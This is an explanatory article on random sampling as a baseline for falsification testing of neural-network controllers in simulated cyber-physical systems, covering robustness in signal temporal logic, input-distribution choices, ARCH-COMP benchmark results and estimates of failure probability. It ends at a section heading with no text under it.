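# Random sampling as a baseline for testing AI-enabled control systems

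## What is tested, and what a random baseline is

An AI-enabled controller is one whose commands come wholly or partly from a learned model, usually a neural network. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, trained such controllers for nine simulated industrial systems, including a cruise control, a rocket lander and a wind turbine. A team will want to test such a controller in a simulator before using it on a real machine. The team has the network, a model of the machine, a written requirement, and a budget, which is the largest number of simulations it can run in one attempt. Each simulation needs an input, such as an hour of changing water demand or a record of how the car ahead speeds up and brakes. There are far more possible inputs than the budget allows, so the team has to choose which ones to simulate.

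The simplest way to choose inputs is to draw them at random. The alternative is guided search, meaning any method that uses the results of earlier simulations, or knowledge of the system, to pick the next input. Researchers mostly use random sampling as a baseline that a guided method should beat. Guided methods often do, sometimes by a lot, but in other cases random sampling finds failures just as reliably, and sooner.

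### The closed loop

A cyber-physical system consists of software and machinery that act on each other over time. Song and colleagues describe such a system in three parts: the plant, which is the physical thing under control; the controller, which reads the plant's state and issues a command; and the external input, which is whatever arrives from outside. In their cruise control, the external input is the acceleration of the car ahead, and the controller is a network that commands an acceleration for the car behind. The system is a closed loop because each command changes the speed and the gap between the cars, and the new values go back into the network a moment later.

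Testing the control loop differs from testing the network alone. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests of the network alone, which look for inference errors, meaning outputs that deviate from the expected output for a given input. A controller's requirement usually concerns the plant, so a single slightly wrong command may not matter, or it may matter a great deal because each command changes the state that the next one is based on.

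A stylised calculation shows how much depends on the loop. Suppose that at every step the network's command is off by just enough to add 1 cm of error to the water level in a tank, and that a fraction a of the existing error carries over to the next step:

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + 1 cm

Suppose the network adds 1 cm of error at every step. If the controller removes half of any deviation before the next step (a = 0.5), the error settles at 2 cm. If it removes nothing (a = 1), the error reaches 20 cm after 20 steps. If it increases the deviation by 20% at each step (a = 1.2), the error reaches nearly 1.9 m after 20 steps. In a real loop a is not constant, and a network may correct deviations well in states like those in its training data and badly elsewhere. The tester cannot tell from single outputs how the error will develop, so they simulate the whole loop for its full duration.

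Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that many requirements only make sense for the combined system. For example, whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on the pedestrian too. They also explain that formal verification can prove properties of small networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for it. Testers therefore treat the system as a black box, giving it an input and recording the resulting trajectory.

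### Requirements and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time, gives the tester an exact way to decide whether a trajectory is acceptable. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the level is below 5 m". The tester combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and with the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until".

Take a water tank whose level must stay below 5 m for an hour. With h(t) for the level in metres at minute t, the requirement is:

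always_[0,60] (h < 5)

At any moment the tank has a margin of 5 − h(t). Robustness, written ρ, turns these momentary margins into one number for the whole run. For "always" it is the smallest of them:

ρ = min over t in [0,60] of (5 − h(t))

A run in which the level peaks at 4.2 m has robustness 0.8, one that peaks at 4.95 m has robustness 0.05, and one that peaks at 5.3 m has robustness −0.3. Negative robustness means the run violated the requirement. A pass-or-fail check would pass the first two runs, although the second came within 5 cm of failing. *Two Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes the change from pass-or-fail to robustness as turning a sudden drop into a slope that a search can climb down.

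"Eventually" takes the largest margin in its interval, because the condition has to hold at only one moment. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. A computer can reduce a long formula to a single number by working outwards from the inequalities. The definition goes back to Fainekos and Pappas, who worked with a close relative of STL called metric temporal logic, and to Donzé and Maler.

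The robustness value mixes units. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) uses an automatic transmission with the requirement that, for 30 seconds, either the vehicle stays under 120 km/h throughout or the engine stays under 4500 revolutions per minute throughout. Suppose a run peaks at 10 km/h below the first limit and 500 revolutions per minute below the second. If the tester calculates each margin by subtraction, the robustness is 500 because "or" takes the larger value, and a slightly higher vehicle speed alone would not change it. Corso and colleagues note that rescaling the variables helps, but rescaling requires their ranges, which the tester may not know in advance.

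### Falsification and the random baseline

Falsification is the search for an input that makes a simulated system violate a stated requirement. An input signal has a value at every instant, so the tester first reduces it to a finite list of values, called control points. Abbas and colleagues hold the throttle constant over each of seven intervals, so each input to their transmission is a list of seven numbers between 0 and 100.

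Here x denotes such a list, and ρ(x) denotes the robustness of the run it produces. The failure set contains every allowed x with ρ(x) < 0, and the task is to find one member of it. The classic algorithm, as Song and colleagues describe it, searches for the smallest ρ(x) and stops when it finds a negative value or the budget runs out. Abbas and colleagues point out that the search can continue past the first failure to look for the worst run, and that when no run fails, the designer can still learn something about the safety margin from the run with the lowest robustness.

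The random baseline addresses the same task in four steps:

1. Draw x from a fixed distribution (uniform over the allowed ranges, unless stated otherwise), ignoring all earlier draws.
2. Simulate the closed loop on x and compute ρ(x).
3. If ρ(x) < 0, stop and report x as a failure.
4. Otherwise return to step 1, until the budget runs out.

One pass through this procedure, from the first draw to the stop, is a trial. A trial may succeed by luck, so researchers run many and report the falsification rate, which is the share of trials that find a failure within the budget. *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical setup from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition of tools for testing and verifying systems with continuous dynamics. In that year's falsification category, each tool had 50 trials per requirement and at most 300 simulations per trial.

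The random procedure uses only the sign of ρ(x). Neither a near miss at 0.05 nor a comfortable pass at 0.8 affects the next draw, so a pass-or-fail check would work just as well, and the simulations can run in any order or all at once. The chance that a trial succeeds depends only on the budget and the failure probability p, which is the chance that one draw lands in the failure set. Abbas and colleagues therefore call uniform random exploration an "ideal measure of the difficulty" of falsifying a property. However, the measure depends on the sampling distribution. Corner sampling, which sets inputs to their minimum or maximum value, is also random, and the same controller will generally have a different p under it.

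### Methods that use the robustness value

Hill climbing makes a small change to the best input so far and keeps the change if robustness falls. It can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the run safer although a failure exists somewhere else. Simulated annealing reduces this danger by sometimes moving to a safer input. The random walk in Abbas and colleagues' tool uses the same kind of rule, and moves from x to a proposed x′ with probability

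min(1, exp(−β(ρ(x′) − ρ(x))))

The walk always accepts an improvement. With β = 1, it still accepts a proposal whose robustness is 0.7 higher about half the time. A larger β makes it accept worse proposals less often, and the tool adjusts β during the run to keep acceptances and rejections roughly balanced.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws inputs in batches from a bell-shaped distribution. After each batch, it shifts and stretches the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest robustness. In *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012) also adapt the distribution during the search, because they consider uniform sampling often a poor way to choose test inputs.

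Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of the simulations so far. The model predicts the robustness of each untested input and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The method then simulates an input whose robustness is likely to be low or whose uncertainty is large. Other surrogate methods train a fast approximation of the simulator, evaluate it thousands of times during the search, and run the real simulator only on the inputs predicted to be most dangerous.

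Tree search builds the input signal one time segment at a time and puts more effort into promising beginnings. FalStar, one of the tools in the 2019 competition, combined it with ordinary optimisation. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses the next piece of the input after observing the system's outputs so far. The tool falsify used this approach in the same competition. A tester can also give a language model the requirement, a description of the system and the results of earlier runs as text, then simulate the inputs it proposes.

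Guided and random methods overlap. Hill-climbing methods generally begin with random samples, as Song and colleagues note. The tool Breach, as configured for the 2019 competition, used its first 100 simulations for up to 64 corner samples followed by quasi-random points, which a fixed rule spreads evenly over the input space. It then started Nelder-Mead, an optimiser that moves a small cluster of points towards lower values. Ernst and colleagues comment that when this configuration consistently finds a failure in fewer than 100 simulations, the requirement is probably trivial to falsify. Such a success is not evidence that guidance helps, because the optimiser has not yet started.

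### An older dispute about random testing

Long before anyone applied random sampling to neural networks, software testers argued about whether it could compete with partition testing. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes that ought to behave alike and tries at least one input from each. In random testing, the tester picks inputs without regard to these classes.

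In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared random and partition testing in simulations and found almost no difference. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, tried to find out why partitioning had shown so little advantage. They report that in one of their cases 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 classes.

Hamlet and Taylor began with a simple model that has K classes, each equally likely to contain a random input, and one partition test per class. Partitioning has its greatest advantage when a single class holds all the failures and every input in that class fails. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure. K random tests all miss that class with probability (1 − 1/K)^K, which is close to 37% when K is large, so random testing still succeeds about 63% of the time. In the more realistic simulations that followed, random testing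 was at least 80% as effective as partition testing under all the settings they tried. The figure fell as low as 77% when they made the failure-prone classes harder for random inputs to hit. They concluded that partitioning helps only when it puts more tests where failures are likely.

Hamlet and Taylor acknowledge that in the case they reproduced from Duran and Ntafos, the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs on average, far more than a released program should. The near-tie between the methods is therefore largely a result about programs that fail often.

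Robustness gives control engineers a measured hint about where failures lie, which the partition testers mostly lacked. In *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2010) used robustness to steer a random walk over inputs, and reported that the walk falsified requirements more consistently than uniform sampling did. Abbas and colleagues extended the work and compared the two methods over 100 trials each, with up to 1000 simulations per trial. The table shows how many trials found a failure in the transmission and in a delta-sigma modulator, an electronic circuit that converts signals.

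| System | Guided walk | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, requirement 1 | 97 | 100 |
| Transmission, requirement 2 | 96 | 100 |
| Transmission, requirement 3 | 51 | 0 |
| Transmission, requirements 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

Random sampling found a failure in every trial on the first two requirements and in none on the third. Its leads of three and four trials on the first two are small enough to be chance, but it was also quicker, averaging 3 seconds against 11 on the first requirement. The modulator rows are the most instructive because only the permitted input range changes, while the circuit and the requirement stay the same. As the range shrinks and failures become harder to find, both methods get worse, but random sampling gets worse much faster.

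Neither system contains a neural network. Song and colleagues ran existing falsification methods on learned controllers and judged them not effective enough, observing that the methods were mostly designed for traditional controllers. So the pattern in the table is a good hypothesis about AI-enabled controllers, but it needs evidence from tests on those controllers.

### Existence, probability and variety

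Hamlet and Taylor insist on distinguishing between testing to find failures and testing to gain confidence in daily operation, which comparisons of testing methods easily confuse. A tester looking for failures should try peculiar inputs, but confidence in daily operation requires inputs that resemble it, and those may seldom produce a failure.

For a controller, the first aim is to determine whether a failure exists. One counterexample is enough to show that it does, however the tester found it, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are no failures.

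Estimating the probability of failure requires more care. The draws must come from a distribution that represents something real, and a guided search deliberately departs from any such distribution. If a guided search finds its first failure at simulation 40, the failure probability p may be far from 1 in 40. Partly for this reason, Corso and colleagues treat falsification and estimating failure probability as separate tasks. They add a third task, finding the most likely failure.

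Engineers repairing the controller will also want to know how varied the failures are. The tank might overflow because inflow surges in the last ten minutes, or because the network closes the outlet valve when inflow rises and falls quickly. Retraining the network on the first kind of failure may not fix the second. The falsification rate does not measure this variety, since a tool that finds only the late surge scores 100% if it finds it in every trial.

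## Choosing the input space and the sampling distribution

The random baseline draws x, a list of numbers, but the simulator takes a signal as input. The tester must first choose the range of each input, the number and spacing of the control points, the interpolation (the rule that fills in the signal between control points), and the distribution of the draws. Two testers who make different choices can both report "uniform random sampling", but they will be measuring different failure probabilities for the same controller.

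### One transmission, two input formats

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for uniform random sampling on a simulated automatic transmission under two sets of input rules. The budget was 1,500 simulations, with ten trials per requirement. In instance 1, the free format, participants choose how to build the throttle and brake signals, which must be piecewise continuous and stay within range. In instance 2, the fixed format, the signals are constant between jumps, which are at least five seconds apart.

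Three of the requirements forbid hasty gear changes. AT51 requires that whenever the gearbox shifts into first gear during the first 30 seconds, it stays there for at least 2.5 seconds. AT52 requires the same for second gear and AT54 for fourth.

| Requirement | Free: trials with a failure | Free: mean simulations | Fixed: trials with a failure | Fixed: mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT51 (first gear) | 1 of 10 | 923 | 10 of 10 | 20.5 |
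| AT52 (second gear) | 10 of 10 | 4.1 | 10 of 10 | 74.1 |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | 3 of 10 | 932 | 10 of 10 | 47.9 |

The means cover successful trials only, and the 923 comes from a single trial because the other nine used up their budget without finding a failure. The transmission and the requirements are the same in both formats, but the fixed format makes the first-gear and fourth-gear failures much easier to find, while the second-gear failure takes about 18 times as many simulations.

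The likely cause is interpolation, although Khandait and colleagues do not state the control points or interpolation method behind the free-format random results. The developers of Ψ-TaLiRo, a toolbox that includes a uniform random sampler, used smooth curves for the free format and piecewise-constant signals for the fixed one. Their Bayesian optimiser's results shifted in the same way as those of random sampling, from 0 to 10 successful trials on AT51 and from a mean of 6.3 to 67.8 simulations on AT52.

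The developers of another tool, ATheNA, studied the transmission model to find which inputs cause failures. They steered their search towards a throttle of 35%, then 0%, then 50% for AT51, and towards a throttle that stays high for the first eight seconds for AT52. A signal that can jump produces the AT51 pattern more readily, and a smooth curve may well do the same for AT52. That would explain the results in the table, although nobody has tested it by changing only the interpolation.

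### Ranges

A wide input range includes inputs the machine will never receive, and a narrow one may exclude every failure. Random sampling almost stopped finding failures in the delta-sigma modulator as the permitted input range shrank. The best guide to choosing the range is usually the machine's specification, such as the travel of a pedal or the rated wind speed of a turbine.

Input ranges can also determine which part of a controller the tester exercises. The 2026 competition includes an engine fuel controller with a normal mode, for throttle angles below 61.2 degrees, and a power mode, for angles from 61.2 to 81.2 degrees. In both modes, the error in the air-fuel ratio must stay below 0.007 from second 11 to second 50. Random sampling found a failure in normal mode in all ten trials, after an average of 25.1 simulations, but found none in power mode in ten trials.

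If the two ranges were merged and each segment's angle drawn independently from 0 to 81.2, fewer than one throttle signal in a million would stay in power mode for the whole run. Each signal has ten segments, and only about a quarter of the merged range lies in power mode.

### Control points and averaging

The same arithmetic applies whenever a failure needs a sustained input. Suppose the tester divides a run into k equal intervals and draws a throttle value between 0 and 100 for each one, independently and uniformly. The average throttle over the run has an expected value of 50 for any k, and its standard deviation is

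100 / √(12k) ≈ 28.9 / √k

The chance that every value lies above 80 is 0.2^k.

| Control points (k) | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that the average exceeds 80 | Chance that every value exceeds 80 | Expected signals with every value above 80 in 1,500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.9 | 20% | 20% | 300 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 8% | 4% | 60 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 1.7% | 0.16% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.00015 |

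Each interval's value is drawn independently, so high and low values tend to cancel out. A car's speed responds to the throttle over many seconds, so it depends more on the average throttle value than on any single one. With ten control points, nearly every random drive is moderate overall, even though the throttle changes often. In either format, random sampling never violated AT1, which requires the car to stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds.

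This is a reason to use few control points, but using too few can make some failures impossible to find. For example, a constant throttle cannot produce a drop followed by a recovery, so if the failure needs one, p is exactly zero and no number of samples will find it. The spacing of the control points should reflect how quickly the real input can change and how quickly the plant responds.

More control points can also make failures easier to find. Another requirement on the fuel controller, AFC27, applies only after the throttle moves from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or back, within 0.05 seconds. The air-fuel error must be small from one to five seconds after that move. More control points allow more of these moves, which give the controller more chances to fail. In *ARCH-COMP Falsification results*, Dokhanchi accepts abrupt changes for such a requirement because they are needed to trigger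 it, but rules out frequent ones because they make falsification easier and the problem less interesting.

### Interpolation

In AFC27, interpolation can also make a requirement impossible to violate. In the fixed format, the throttle holds each of ten values for five seconds and then jumps to the next. If a tester joined the same values with straight lines instead, the throttle could change by at most 61.2 degrees in five seconds, or about 0.6 degrees in 0.05 seconds. The requirement applies only after a change of more than 31 degrees in 0.05 seconds, so it would never be triggered, and every run would pass whatever the controller did.

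Piecewise-constant signals suit inputs that switch between values, such as a digital setpoint, and their sharp steps often stress a controller. Straight lines or smooth curves are more plausible for physical quantities like wind speed. A tester who is unsure can run the baseline with two interpolations and report both results.

### Four kinds of distribution

Uniform sampling makes every value in the range equally likely. It needs no knowledge of the system, and p is then the fraction of the input space on which the system fails. But that fraction depends on which parameters are used to describe the inputs. For example, drawing a wave's period uniformly gives a different distribution of waves than drawing its frequency uniformly.

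Corner sampling counteracts the averaging, because four throttle values have a 6.25% chance of all being at the maximum, while four uniform values have a 0.16% chance of all being above 80. It works well when moving an input further in one direction always brings the system closer to failure. It does badly on requirements like AT6a, which limits the car's speed only if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. ATheNA's developers aimed for an average throttle of about 45% there, since a higher throttle would push the engine past 3,000 and the speed limit would no longer apply.

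Quasi-random methods spread the inputs more evenly than independent draws do. Latin hypercube sampling with N inputs divides each parameter's range into N equal strips and places one input in each strip, pairing the strips of different parameters at random. If the controller fails whenever one particular parameter is in its top 5%, 20 Latin hypercube inputs are certain to include a failure, while 20 independent draws miss it 36% of the time. This advantage largely disappears when several parameters must be extreme together. Each Latin hypercube input is still uniformly distributed on its own, so on average the sample contains no more signals with every value above 80 than independent draws would.

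The Halton sequence generates each coordinate by writing 1, 2, 3 and so on in a prime base, reversing the digits and placing them after the point. The first coordinate uses base 2, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on. The second uses base 3 and the third uses base 5. Sobol sequences use binary arithmetic for every coordinate and cover the space most evenly when the number of sampled inputs is a power of two.

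Halton points become less useful with many control points. One of the competition's benchmarks, a line of five cars, has two inputs with 20 segments each, so x has 40 coordinates. The last two use the bases 167 and 173. For the first 166 points of a plain Halton sequence, both coordinates climb together, so no test has one high and the other low. Scrambling the digits helps. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool Breach as taking Halton samples from a starting point that depends on a random seed.

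Quasi-random sampling, like the random baseline, chooses inputs without using the simulation results, but its inputs are not independent of each other. Testers should label these inputs separately because formulas that assume independent draws do not apply to them exactly.

An operational distribution matches the inputs the controller will receive in service, including how often each occurs and how the values depend on each other over time. For the transmission, a tester could replay randomly chosen stretches of recorded driving or fit a statistical model to the recordings. Drivers hold a steady throttle on motorways and rarely press both pedals, and independent uniform draws reproduce neither habit. An operational distribution is better for estimating a real-world failure rate than for finding a first failure, and it omits whatever the recordings leave out.

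### Hybrid-Corner-Random

A tester can try both corners and interior points, since nobody knows in advance which will reveal a failure. In *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method*, Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues (2022) proposed Hybrid-Corner-Random (HCR) as a baseline for judging more sophisticated methods. HCR starts at a corner and then alternates between untried corners and uniform random points. When it runs out of corners, it continues with random points alone. Like the random baseline, it uses only the pass-or-fail result.

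If sampling the corners doesn't help, HCR needs only about twice as many simulations as uniform sampling. However, the number of corners doubles with each added parameter. With two inputs and seven control points each, there are 16,384 corners, and a budget of 1,000 simulations covers about 3% of them.

Ramezani and colleagues tested HCR on the 2019 competition's benchmarks and several others, with 20 runs of up to 1,000 simulations per requirement. They compared it with corners and uniform sampling, each used alone, and with three guided methods: Nelder-Mead, SNOBFIT (which fits local models around the points tried so far) and their own line search. Uniform sampling falsified more than corners, but corners were faster where they worked. HCR outperformed both, and also outperformed Nelder-Mead over the whole set. It needed only one simulation to falsify one of the requirements for the line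 of cars. Line search falsified the most overall, because corners and uniform sampling both failed on some of the same requirements.

None of these methods could falsify a steam condenser whose controller is a recurrent neural network. In *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Input Pulse Generators*, Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2021) examined a failing input that other researchers had found using knowledge of the model. It switched regularly between the two ends of the input range, which independent draws at 20 control points almost never do. When they replaced the control points with a square wave and varied only its period, HCR found a failure in all 20 runs, after 221 simulations on average, compared with 81 for Nelder-Mead and 96 for line search.

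The success on the condenser is partly due to prior knowledge, since the idea for the wave came from a known failure. The competition asks participants not to build knowledge about the solutions into their input settings. The results on other systems are better evidence for square waves. With the period as the only free parameter, HCR falsified 35 of the 44 requirements, each in every run.

Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024) compared signal shapes systematically in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*. They tested HCR and three guided methods on 44 requirements, running each method five times per requirement. TuRBO and πBO are versions of Bayesian optimisation. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 220 when each input signal had three parameters.

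| Signal shape | HCR | Line search | TuRBO | πBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pieces | 200 | 213 | 205 | 211 |
| Straight lines | 160 | 180 | 180 | 178 |
| Smooth curves | 160 | 173 | 170 | 170 |
| Square wave | 185 | 207 | 214 | 204 |
| Sine wave | 185 | 193 | 175 | 194 |

With constant pieces, HCR has 13 fewer successes than the best guided method. Switching HCR from constant pieces to straight lines reduces its successes by 40. On these benchmarks, the choice of signal shape can matter more than the choice between HCR and a guided search. HCR with constant pieces has more successes than every guided method with straight lines.

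The HCR figures warrant some caution. In all 13 combinations of signal shape and parameter count in the study, HCR's total is exactly five times the number of requirements it falsified, so it falsified each requirement in all five runs or in none. Independent runs on hard requirements would normally give some mixed results. In the 2021 experiments, for example, HCR falsified one requirement in 45% of runs. Perhaps the five runs shared a random seed, in which case they amount to one run per requirement.

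### Invalid and impossible inputs

Drawing each parameter separately can produce combinations that no real machine would receive. For example, the competition's rules explicitly allow its transmission to receive full throttle and full brake at the same time. A failure under such an input still breaks the written requirement, but an engineer may reasonably decline to fix it.

Testers can discard invalid inputs and draw again, but this changes the distribution. Suppose a tester draws throttle and brake independently and uniformly from 0 to 100%, and keeps only pairs that add up to at most 100%. Half of all pairs pass. Only 4% of those have a throttle above 80%, compared with 20% of all pairs, because a high throttle is valid only with a light brake. The rule therefore also removes most of the hard acceleration from the tests.

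A tester could instead draw one pedal value between −100 (full brake) and 100 (full throttle). This never presses both pedals at once, and about a tenth of draws set the throttle above 80%. The two rules differ slightly in what they allow, but either could be described as "uniform over valid inputs".

Rejecting whole signals also needs more attempts as the number of control points grows. If half of the pairs are valid, a signal with seven pairs passes about once in 128 attempts, and one with 20 pairs about once in a million. Redrawing only the invalid pairs takes far fewer draws and gives the same distribution, provided that the rule applies to each moment separately. If the rule links moments, for example by limiting how fast the throttle may change, redrawing individual pairs generally gives a different distribution. Clipping invalid values to the nearest valid one concentrates samples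 on the boundary, which is a partial form of corner sampling.

Restricting the combinations of input values sometimes makes failures easier to find. On one transmission requirement in the 2021 square-wave experiments, HCR found no failures in 20 runs, even with the amplitude free to vary. Ramezani and colleagues then made the throttle high when the brake was low and vice versa, and HCR found a failure in every run, after 71 simulations on average.

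A comparison with random sampling also depends on whether discarded inputs count against the budget. GLLMPro, a tool in the 2026 competition, uses a language model to propose inputs and discards malformed, duplicate and out-of-range proposals before simulation. Its developers do not count the discarded proposals against the budget. That is reasonable when simulations take most of the time, as long as the random baseline's discarded inputs are not counted either.

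### What to report

Published baseline results can differ by more than chance would explain. In the 2022 study, neither uniform sampling nor corners falsified transmission requirements 7 to 9 in the fixed format. These appear to be AT6a and its two variants, judging by their order in the benchmark. In the 2026 results, uniform sampling falsified all three in every trial, taking 157 to 472 simulations on average, depending on the requirement. The fixed format limits how often a signal may jump but leaves the number of values open, so the two groups may have used different control points.

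On AFC27, uniform sampling found no failure in ten trials in 2026. Yet Part-X estimated that between 59% and 73% of the input space fails, and at that rate uniform sampling should usually find a failure on the first or second draw. The competition's validator confirmed none of the Part-X failures, but it confirmed failures from the guided tool ForeSee in all ten trials, after only 2.5 simulations on average. The random sampler was probably running with different settings, which is a reason to be careful with the other random-sampling results on the fuel controller too.

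The free-format random results for the transmission in the 2026 report are identical, to the decimal, to those in the *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), so the two sets of results should count as one experiment.

For someone else to repeat a random baseline, its authors need to state:

- the range and units of every input, and any initial conditions that vary;
- the number of control points, their times, the interpolation, and the length of the run;
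- the distribution of every parameter and any dependence between them, with the random generator and the seeds;
- the rule for invalid inputs, and whether discarded ones count against the budget;
- the budget, the number of trials, and the exact requirement with its thresholds;
- the version of the simulator and its time step.

Testers should publish the failing inputs at full precision. In the 2026 competition, the validator rejected some throttle signals for reaching the forbidden value of 61.2 degrees. The original values were all slightly below the limit, but exporting them to a text file had rounded them up.

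Most of the description for the transmission fits into a few lines: "Throttle ranges from 0 to 100 and brake from 0 to 325, and both can be applied at once. Each input takes seven values, each held for five seconds, in a run of 33 seconds. All 14 values are independent and uniform. The budget is 1,500, and there are ten trials, with seeds 1 to 10."

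## Using random runs to measure how rare failures are

A random trial's chance of finding a failure depends only on the simulation budget and the failure probability p, so a tester can also estimate p from the number of simulations that random trials need to find a failure. The estimate holds only for the chosen input space and distribution.

### From p to the number of simulations

Each draw misses the failure set with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, N of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so

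chance of at least one failure in N draws = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The expected wait, W, is the average number of simulations up to and including the first failure. The first simulation always costs one. With probability 1 − p it passes, and the tester is back at the start:

W = 1 + (1 − p) · W, which gives W = 1/p

If p is 0.001, the average wait for a failure is 1,000 simulations, but half of all waits end by simulation 693, and one in twenty lasts longer than about 3,000. In general, a tester needs about 3/p simulations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The next table applies the formulas to a budget of 1,500 simulations, the limit in the 2026 competition.

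| p | Expected wait | Chance that a trial finds a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 0.002 | 500 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 78% |
| 0.0002 | 5,000 | 26% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 1.5% |

Failures are ten times as common in one of the top two rows as in the other, a difference that is visible in the number of simulations but not in the falsification rate.

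### Estimating p from trials

A trial that finds its first failure at simulation k has probability (1 − p)^(k−1) · p. A trial that uses up its budget of B simulations without a failure has probability (1 − p)^B. Let F be the number of trials that found a failure, and T the number of simulations in all trials together, including the unsuccessful ones. Multiplying the probabilities of all the trials gives

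p^F · (1 − p)^(T − F)

This is largest when p = F/T, so the best estimate is simply failures found divided by simulations run.

Khandait and colleagues publish counts and means for uniform random sampling but no estimates of p, so the estimates in this section come from applying F/T to their figures. For example, AT2 requires the transmission's engine to stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for ten seconds. In the free format, random sampling found a failure in all ten trials, after 7.6 simulations on average. That makes 76 simulations in total, so p is about 10/76, or 0.13.

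Ten failures are not many, so the estimate needs an interval. When every trial succeeds, the ends of the exact 95% interval are:

- lower end: the p at which F failures would arrive within T simulations only 2.5% of the time;
- upper end: the p at which they would take T simulations or more only 2.5% of the time.

Statistical software gives the interval's limits as quantiles of the beta distribution. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile with parameters F and T − F + 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile with parameters F and T − F. For AT2 the interval runs from 0.065 to 0.22.

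Stopping on a failure also makes F/T slightly too high on average. When every trial finds a failure, (F − 1)/(T − 1) removes the bias, which for AT2 gives 0.12 instead of 0.13. The bias matters much less than the width of the interval. For small p, the standard error is roughly p/√F, or about a third of p after ten failures. Reducing it to a tenth of p takes 100 failures, which at p = 0.001 means about 100,000 simulations.

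### Trials that hit the budget

CCx requires each gap between neighbouring cars in the line of five to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. In the free format, random sampling found a failure in seven of ten trials. The published mean is 338.1 simulations, which might be read as the number random sampling needs to break CCx.

Random sampling needs about three times as many simulations to find a failure as the mean of about 338 suggests. That mean covers only the seven successful trials, which used about 2,367 simulations in total. The other three trials used 1,500 each without finding a failure. Together, the ten trials found seven failures in about 6,870 simulations, so the estimated probability of failure is about 0.001 per simulation, and the expected wait for a failure is about 980 simulations.

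For rare failures, the mean over successful trials is a poor measure of how rare the failure is. If p is tiny, a successful trial is about equally likely to succeed at any of its 1,500 simulations, so the mean will be near 750 whether p is one in a hundred thousand or one in ten million.

The CCx results show how much the simulation budget affects the published mean. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report*, set no limit on the number of simulations and list nine successful random trials with a mean of 667.8. Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report*, introduced the limit of 1,500 and list seven successes with a mean of 338.1. Nearly all the other random results for the free format are the same in both years, so these are almost certainly the same runs with two late successes cut off. The two missing successes would have taken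 about 1,820 simulations on average, which is consistent with that cutoff.

The cut-off halves the mean but barely changes the estimate of p. If the tenth trial in 2022 stopped at 2,000 simulations, the limit that Ψ-TaLiRo's developers set for their own optimisers that year, p is 0.0011, compared with 0.0010 from the shortened runs.

An exact interval is less straightforward when some trials hit the budget. One method uses only the number of successful trials. Each trial succeeds with probability P = 1 − (1 − p)^B, and seven successes in ten give an exact 95% interval for P of 0.35 to 0.93. Solving for p,

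p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/B)

which gives 0.0003 to 0.0018 for CCx. This method throws away the information on when each failure arrived, but it needs no approximation.

### When no run fails

If N random runs all pass, F/T is zero. Zero is the best single estimate, but it is hardly a safe one. A more useful number is the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If p were so large that N passes in a row had less than a 5% chance, the tester can reject it. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

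p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Random sampling never violated AT1, the transmission's speed limit, in ten trials of 1,500 simulations. That gives N = 15,000, so p is at most 3/15,000, or 0.0002, with 95% confidence.

Guided tools find failures of AT1, even though 15,000 random runs in a row passed. Those passes therefore could not show whether the system was safe. They put an upper bound on how often it fails under this distribution, and no finite number of passes can bring that bound to zero.

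The bound also requires independent draws. A guided search uses earlier results to choose where to run each simulation, and might run 1,400 out of 1,500 in one small part of the space, so 3/N does not apply when it finds no failures. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) regard this as a major limitation of guided falsification. A guided search finds failures sooner, but when it finds none, the tester has no basis for saying that the system is even probably safe. They argue that this keeps falsification out of certification procedures.

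### The steam condenser

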